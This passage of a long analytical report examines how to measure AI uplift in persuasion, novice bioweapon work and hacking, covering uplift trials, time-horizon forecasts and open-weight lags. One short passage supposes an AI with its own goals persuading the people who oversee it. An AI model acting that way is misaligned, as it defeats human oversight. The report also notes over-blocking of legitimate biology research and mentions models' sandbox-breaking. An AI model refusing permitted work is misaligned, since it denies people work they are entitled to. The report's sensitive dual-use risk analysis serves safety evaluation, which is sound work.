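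OpenAI's decision makes more sense alongside the conditions it set for tracked categories in the same revision. Persuasion is a poor fit for two of them, which require the harm to be net new and to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Governments ran large propaganda campaigns long before chatbots existed, and public opinion usually changes slowly enough for others to notice and respond.

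Google gives a different reason in its framework: people could misuse highly manipulative models in ways that "could reasonably result in large scale harm". Its staff also said that the new threshold put into practice their earlier research on how AI manipulates people, so Google believed it had a way to measure the ability. It still calls the threshold exploratory.

Other developers also continue to treat persuasion as a risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Shanghai AI Lab counts persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of risk.

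The practical disagreement is mostly about whether to check for dangerous persuasion before or after release. Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to catch a mass campaign run through a company's own servers, because the campaign needs many thousands of conversations and the company can see them. It works much less well for a model that anyone can download, or for a scheme that needs only a few conversations with one important person. OpenAI made its decision six months before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments. Their results strengthen the case for testing before release, because they show that researchers can measure AI persuasion against human experts fairly precisely.

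Whether a model will argue for a harmful position is separate from how persuasive it is. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models were less likely to argue for harmful positions than earlier versions, while newer Gemini models were more likely to.

### Why beating experts may not swing an election

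The number of votes an election campaign can win depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the audience for digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A message that 10 million people see can easily persuade more people than one that is twice as persuasive but reaches 10,000.

Suppose a campaign wants to change 10,000 votes, and one in 20 conversations with an AI changes a vote. If ordinary paid persuaders are less effective by the same ratio as in the experiments, they need about 55 conversations to change one vote. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages, compared with an assumed 5 pence for the AI.

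| | AI | Ordinary paid persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations needed | 200,000 | 550,000 |
| Cost of the persuaders | £10,000 | £1.54 million |
| Total cost if listeners also receive £2.80 each | £570,000 | £3.08 million |

The AI costs 154 times less than the human persuaders, but its greater persuasiveness accounts for less than a factor of three of that difference. The rest comes from its low price, and an AI no more persuasive than an ordinary person would have the same price advantage. On these assumptions, exceeding ordinary human persuasiveness adds real risk, but much less than cheap automated conversation itself does.

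The last row matters because the researchers paid their participants to read the political arguments. A campaign would have to get busy people to spend 14 minutes reading them, and if it had to pay them at the same rate, the AI's cost advantage would fall from 154 times to about five times. Better arguments don't solve this problem or get an account past a platform's checks on who is opening it.

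The campaign would need even more conversations because the effects fade. If 14% of the AI's effect remained on election day, it would need about 1.4 million conversations instead of 200,000. It would do better to hold them in the final week, but every other campaign would then be competing for the same voters' attention, and some would also be using AI. In the experiments, participants heard from only one persuader, and nobody argued the other side afterwards.

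Repeated conversations could offset some of the fading. An AI can talk to the same person every week at almost no cost, which few human campaigns could afford. Whether this would work is unknown. Participants could take part several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different topic each time, so the results don't show what further conversations on the same subject would add. If the AI's advantage comes from supplying new claims, later conversations may add less as it runs out of them.

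What an actor needs besides a persuasive model depends on the actor, as in the hospital scenario. A small foreign group would still lack an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has one, since hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week, often about politics, and it could influence them by choosing which positions its model argues for. Greater persuasive ability could be nearly all that such a company still lacks, although users might notice a consistent bias and leave.

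Mass fraud does not require better-than-expert persuasion, because it needs only a small fraction of a very large number of people to respond. Automated phishing emails already did about as well as expert-written ones in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. A more persuasive AI would help more with a long investment scam, where the criminal has to answer a victim's doubts for weeks. Google's investment results are the closest evidence for that, but risking a £1 bonus from a researcher is very different from deciding whether to send £50,000 to a stranger.

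### Influencing a few important people

An AI's reach matters much less if it has to persuade only five people. A minister, a central banker or the head of an AI company can make decisions that affect millions, and many such people may already use an AI assistant every day. The effect of a conversation would also need to last only until they signed off on a decision.

A modest advantage over human experts can make a large difference when the AI has to persuade several people. Suppose all five members of a board oppose a proposal, and three have to change their minds for it to pass. With the 48% conversion rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI, the chance of converting at least three is 46%. With 34%, the highest rate for any of their human groups, it is 22%. An AI that is about 1.4 times as likely to convert each member is therefore about twice as likely to win the vote.

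An AI that had goals of its own could use the same advantage on the people who are supposed to check its work. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, which doesn't require a large audience.

The board calculation favors the AI. It assumes that board members respond like survey volunteers with no personal stake in the answer, and that they decide independently. Real board members talk to each other, have staff who look for mistakes, and may have to defend the decision in public. They also usually know the subject well, and the AI's lead was smaller with better-informed participants. If one member suddenly argued for something strange, the others might become suspicious, which would make the remaining votes harder to win.

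These objections lower the probability but don't remove the danger, because an attacker can look for boards with weak safeguards and isolated members. They are also why experiments on the general public can't settle the question. A more relevant test would give experienced officials a realistic decision to make, colleagues who could challenge them, and several weeks with an AI adviser. It would then compare their choices with those of officials who had a skilled human adviser instead.

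## Helping a novice toward a biological weapon

Analysts disagree about what stops a person with no biological training from making a biological weapon, whereas they broadly agree that most criminal hackers lack the skill to find and exploit zero-days. Even if a test shows that a model is excellent at some part of biology, analysts may therefore still disagree about whether that part matters.

Novices get so much attention because few people both want to kill on a large scale and know how to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason successful biological attacks have been so rare. An AI that supplied the missing expertise could raise the risk even if no one became more violent.

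### Four candidates for the bottleneck

One capability this scenario may depend on is supplying knowledge. Most of the relevant science is public, but it is scattered across technical papers that a novice would struggle to find or understand. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a full answer to a question and searching for the pieces alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their models' answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The skill needed to find and understand public information weakens this reply.

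A novice who has the facts may still be unable to choose an approach, order the steps and foresee what they will require. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, said it was answering questions that he "hadn't thought to ask". If this kind of planning is the main obstacle for novices, a model that suggests the next step unprompted is more dangerous than one that only answers the user's questions.

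Troubleshooting experiments is a third possibility. Delicate experiments often fail for reasons that aren't obvious, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes diagnosing and fixing these failures as a skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

The last candidate is hands-on skill that is hard to put into words, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but that most of the difficult steps are physical and take years of practice. She adds that someone with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing all seven.

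That arithmetic is right, but it supports her conclusion less than it seems. If AI made three of the seven steps certain, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 6.3%. That is still low for one person, but the eightfold increase matters if many people try. The calculation also assumes only one try per step. With three independent tries at each step, the chance of finishing would be 39% even without AI's help.

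Jia, Bostock and Mak also dispute the premise in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They work with SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

Each candidate capability needs a different test. Written questions can measure knowledge and some problem-solving, and experts can grade a plan, but only a laboratory test can show whether a novice has the manual skill.

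### How an uplift trial works

To measure how much AI helps a novice, researchers recruit people with about a novice's level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group gets the internet, because a real attacker would have that anyway, and the other group gets the internet and the AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

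The task has to be a stand-in that takes similar skills but produces something harmless. The researchers set the scoring rules in advance, and the scorers shouldn't know which group the work came from.

The largest public laboratory trial of this kind ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions and a fully equipped laboratory, but the only instruction they received was safety training and each task's goal. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group used the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

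| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the core task that most people managed | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. AI may also have helped elsewhere, since the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

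The result surprised nearly everyone. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including 17 virologists, to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. This is a reason to doubt risk estimates that rely on experts' guesses about what novices can do.

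The low success rates also support Olvera's argument. People who could retry as often as they liked still mostly failed, so many of them must have kept getting the same things wrong, rather than failing by independent accidents.

### What sample size and model age do to the result

Hong and colleagues sized their trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

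The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at building viruses, but only weak evidence that the models made no difference. It would probably not have detected a doubling from 6.6%, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Volunteers had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had already replaced the models tested.

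The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, testing several models at once, and using the results to check whether quicker tests can be trusted. Between trials, a company would still rely on the quick tests alone for months. He thinks that may be tolerable when the company can tighten safeguards later, but not when it has released a model it can't take back.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

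One side of the dispute took the laboratory result to confirm that tacit knowledge is the barrier, and the other replied that the models weren't good enough yet. To find out which side was right, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They published their findings in November 2026.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) focuses on one core task in which volunteers had to make some choices at a computer before starting the physical work. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested poor hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used wrong ones at the bench. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked, so the success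 rate for the physical work may have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given bad advice on those choices. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to the SecureBio and RAND team, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

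This is strong evidence against the view that hands-on skill explains the whole result. Skill may still matter, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed. Those 29 may also have been more able or more careful than the rest, in which case correcting everyone's choices would not raise the overall success rate to 41%. The claim that newer models would help more still rests on old transcripts and new answers to the same questions. Repeating the trial with newer models would test it directly.

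### Trials that grade plans

Planning is easier to test because it doesn't require a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials, which Amazon ran. Amazon asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by a fictional character, and 139 of them worked on biology. One group had only the internet, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third group planned with the internet on one day and revised its plans with the model on the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

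Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one score improved by a tenth of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. No biology score met all three conditions, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Experts gave the assisted biology plans a 7% chance of leading to a successful release, according to the lowest of the study's averages.

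The rule could miss a model that helps people start a plan but not improve one. It is still possible to meet, as the same model did for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards and retested the model, it no longer met the rule. In all four fields, experts rated some of the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's, including in 19% of the assisted plans in biology. Teaching at that level evidently isn't enough to produce an expert-level plan.

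*Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, both groups would get the same result on a pass-or-fail test, which would hide the drop of about a third in failures.

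In September 2026, Anthropic published results for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top score. The model's first plans were too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their work.

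A harmless exercise with the same model suggests how much it may help trained people. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no group without AI, so it wasn't an uplift trial, but the results fit the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, that AI can help experts work in neighbouring disciplines.

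### High scores and small effects

AI matched human experts on written tests some time ago and is now well ahead. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, contains difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times reports scores for experts, AI models alone and novices using AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a similar test about human pathogens.

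| Test | Human experts | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 28% | 55–61% (latest models) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | – | 48–61% |

The novices with AI beat the experts but scored only about half as high as the latest models working alone. The novices used older models, which explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that people miss much of the help a model could give them, perhaps by asking the wrong question or overruling a right answer.

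The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from Scale AI's research division. In the study, ten people without a scientific background took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 people who could program did the longer computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This effect is far larger than any found in a laboratory.

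The two kinds of result are compatible, because the expert who wrote the test question has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. At the bench, the novice has to do all that, recognise whether the answer is sensible and then carry it out. In the Massachusetts trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at the task Hong and colleagues could analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they mainly needed to watch someone do the work.

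An AI system that answers questions well may also have poor judgement about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug and genetics research and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Unlike an experienced biologist, a novice probably couldn't supply such a hint.

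The written scores suggest that little or no gap remains for someone who lacks only specialist knowledge, such as a trained biologist moving into virology. The laboratory trial suggests that the gap for a complete novice was wide in mid-2025, and nobody has measured it properly since. The most important case to test may be trained people using current models in a laboratory, but that test is harder to arrange because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to score.

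### Safeguards without proof

AI companies took precautions before they had this evidence. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people seeking such weapons. OpenAI and Google also added precautions that year. Anthropic has since "conservatively treated" its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, though it acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether they can.

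Companies have reason to act before a trial finds strong uplift, partly because filters that block dangerous requests can take months to build. Adding safeguards too late would also be a far more expensive mistake than adding them unnecessarily. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An extra 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance that a model gives that much help would justify spending heavily on safeguards that work.

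The forecasts behind this calculation are very uncertain. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the estimates also included laboratory accidents. Someone who accepts a figure at the low end could reasonably conclude that the safeguards cost more than they save.

A filter that stops a novice may also stop a vaccine researcher. Some scientists told the New York Times that tighter limits could slow medical breakthroughs, as SFist reported. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology. The current public model, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less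 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a weaker model answers those requests instead. Researchers can apply for access to a less restricted version.

Other critics think the companies are not cautious enough. One company added safeguards after Relman's tests, but he considered them insufficient. Another expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

Critics have also questioned how Anthropic decides that its models have not reached its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic called that decision for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, objected that most of the case rested on exercises with perhaps fewer than ten experts. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision for the next model but wanted Anthropic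 to say what score would have changed it. This is a fair request, because no plan in the latest exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and without a stated limit nobody outside the company can tell whether a 5 would have been too high.

Precaution can also weaken a developer's incentive to find out what its model can do. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of one company's staff, but the model's abilities also matter to governments, rivals and developers who release models for anyone to download. They would learn more from a new laboratory trial than from another precautionary decision to treat a model as dangerous.

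## Forecasting when a gap will close

The Massachusetts laboratory trial took so long that companies had replaced the models it tested by the time its results appeared. Anyone preparing for a dangerous capability therefore needs a rough idea of how large the gap will be in a year or two, as well as how large it is now. For hacking, researchers measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, calculate how fast that length has been growing, and extend the trend. Biology and persuasion have no comparable trend, so forecasts depend mostly on expert judgement.

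### From task times to a date

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

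A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. Some tasks of the same length are harder for an AI than others, so its chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon may be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

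Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers describe progress by its doubling time. If the doubling time stays constant, then:

*Time to threshold = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold horizon ÷ current horizon)*

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 3 hours, and an analyst has decided that the hospital attack needs a horizon of 40 hours. Four doublings would take the horizon from 3 to 48 hours, so reaching 40 takes slightly fewer, about 3.7. The gap closes in about 30 months if the doubling time is 8 months, and in about 18 months if it is 4.7 months.

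### Doubling times that kept shrinking

Both doubling times come from AISI, which published them together in 2026. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024 in the 80% horizon on its short hacking tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

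AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that AISI had measured the past trend fairly well, but not that the trend would continue, and the next two models were far outside it.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

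METR's newest estimate of the growth rate is faster still, although it mostly covers software tasks, not hacking specifically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

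The forecast changes by well over a year depending on which of these figures is used. The dates below start from a three-hour horizon in February 2026, when the two best models in the Lyptus study were new.

| Doubling time | Estimate | Months from 3 to 40 hours | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 30 | August 2028 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 21 | November 2027 |
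| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 18 | August 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 13 | March 2027 |

There is no newer hacking horizon to add to the table. AISI's latest cyber result, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), is a set of success rates on one simulated network. AISI calls the result a sign of "rapid advance" since April, but these rates can't go into the formula.

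### Errors in the starting point

The current horizon is uncertain too, mainly because it depends on how much computing the testers allow. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress and shortens the forecast wait for a 40-hour horizon from 21 months to 11.

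Other choices of method can matter even more. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a forerunner of the Lyptus study, found a 50% hacking horizon of only six minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. Peters acknowledged that the models had only one attempt at each task. Eight months later, Lyptus measured a horizon of three hours. The two studies found nearly the same doubling time, but the Lyptus trend implies that the best models of June 2025 already had a horizon of over an hour, about eleven times what Peters found.

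*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an error that large would shift the forecast by about six months. The shift would be smaller if the analyst had set the threshold using the same kind of human times, because the error would affect both numbers and partly cancel.

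### Which horizon would be enough

The 40 hours in the example is a judgment rather than a measurement. An analyst has to argue that a model with that horizon could do what the hospital group can't, and another analyst could reasonably pick a different number. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and three months of full-time work is about 480 hours. At AISI's February rate, using 480 hours instead of 40 delays the forecast date by 17 months, to December 2028.

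OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in September 2026. For horizons to grow from 3 hours to 480 in under seven months, they would have had to double about once a month, much faster than anyone has measured. More likely, 480 hours was the wrong threshold. METR doesn't count a task as long if it splits easily into independent pieces, as a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words does. Looking for a flaw in a large program is partly a search of that kind. OpenAI let Astra share the work among up to 64 copies of itself, so work that would take one expert months did not necessarily require a model with a horizon of months.

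The formula gives September 2026 if an analyst starts from the 10.5-hour horizon and uses METR's 3.6-month doubling time with the 40-hour threshold, but this match is not evidence that the method works, because it depends on choosing the inputs afterwards. METR published that doubling time two months after OpenAI's decision, and in February there was no particular reason to choose 40 hours over other thresholds.

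Benchmark scores have the same problem as horizons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A small rise in a score might accompany a huge change in what people can do with the model, or almost none. Horizons are meant to fix this by using hours, which at least have a meaning outside the test. But an extra hour of horizon may make no difference to an attack if the model still can't do one of the steps the attack requires.

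Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. In the company data, AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. The task length AI could handle at OpenAI with that reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied.

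The results are different at 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026.

| Length of task for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. By these estimates, models got much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones, which suggests that Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth can both be real. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

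Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on the attack. Criminals can retry building an exploit in private, so the 50% horizon, or one for an even lower success rate, is the better guide to that step. The 80% horizon is more useful for judging whether an AI could move through a hospital's network, because one failure there may raise the alarm.

A time horizon makes little sense for persuasion, because a conversation about politics takes 14 minutes whether or not it changes anyone's mind, and the danger depends on how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Biology has long tasks, but success often can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the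 same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November tests support this warning. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Running out of long tasks

Benchmark saturation makes a time horizon hardest to measure as it approaches a high threshold. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold is 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the model's central estimate implies a crossing in about seven months. The crossing is about a year away if the true horizon is at the bottom of the interval, and has already happened if it is at the top.

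Results also become more sensitive to the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. Correcting it lowered those horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. By May, METR was warning that the tasks it then had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the newest models succeeded so often without the cap on tokens that AISI could not calculate a horizon at all.

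METR's November update added much longer tasks, but someone has to measure or estimate how long such tasks take a person. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take at least 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models' horizons could grow from 32 to 64 hours before the specialists finished.

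### The record of expert forecasts

Experts can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a planned increase in computing or an expected shortage of training data. Their record on AI capabilities is mixed. In January 2026, the best measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that it would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40. An estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

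Cotra's January forecast looks better now. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast's median and well inside its range, although the comparison isn't exact because METR used new tasks. Cotra may have been wrong to reject the forecast in March. A single noisy measurement was a poor reason to do so, especially one with an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's.

Predictions of a slowdown have done less well so far. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results, and could not keep raising its share of their computing forever. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which was still METR's figure in November, though the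 slowdown may come in 2027.

Experts also expected AI to speed up its own development less than it apparently has. METR concluded in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the change, probably, to AI's help with research. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The cause is still disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

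If progress is speeding up, assuming a constant doubling time will overestimate how long a gap takes to close. For example, if the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, going from 3 hours to 40 hours takes about 14 months, compared with 18 months at a constant doubling time.

Two other expert forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. AISI underestimated AI when it predicted that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy, a hacking task. The forecasters of the Massachusetts biology trial greatly overestimated what novices could do with AI. Experts may be underestimating what a model can do alone on a task with a checkable result and overestimating what untrained people can do with a model's help, though two cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

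### A different date for each actor

The hospital group may not be able to get past the best model's safeguards, so its gap may close only when an open-weight model, whose safeguards it can remove, reaches the same capability. Even a perfect forecast for the best model would therefore not give the date when the group's gap closes.

Several groups have estimated how long that takes for hacking.

- AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It was about four months on short tasks and seven on simulated networks, where AISI had fewer tests.
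- Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is still shrinking. Adding four to seven months to Astra's release in early September 2026 gives a date between January and April 2027 for an open-weight model with similar hacking ability. This is a guess based on average lags, and Astra may take longer to match because it was an unusually large advance. The longer lag on simulated networks suggests that open-weight models catch up more slowly on long attacks than on short tasks.

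When horizons double faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the leader's horizon is 2.8 times as long as that of a model seven months behind. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 3.8 times as long. The group's model could therefore fall further behind the best one in ability and still reach any fixed threshold sooner than it would at the slower rate, and the fixed threshold is what matters to the hospitals.

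The date when a gap closes for novices also depends on how easy the tools are to use. In RAND's tests, both novices and fairly technical users with 2025 chatbots failed the harder hacking puzzles. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that public models have since put such puzzles within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A forecast based on what novices could do with a chatbot is therefore already out of date. However, the puzzles have no defenders, so solving them doesn't show that a novice could hack a hospital.

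An intelligence agency that stole the weights of a closed model could use the model without restrictions while the company was still testing it before release. The gap would then close for the agency earlier than outsiders could forecast from public models.

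## Choosing warning signs

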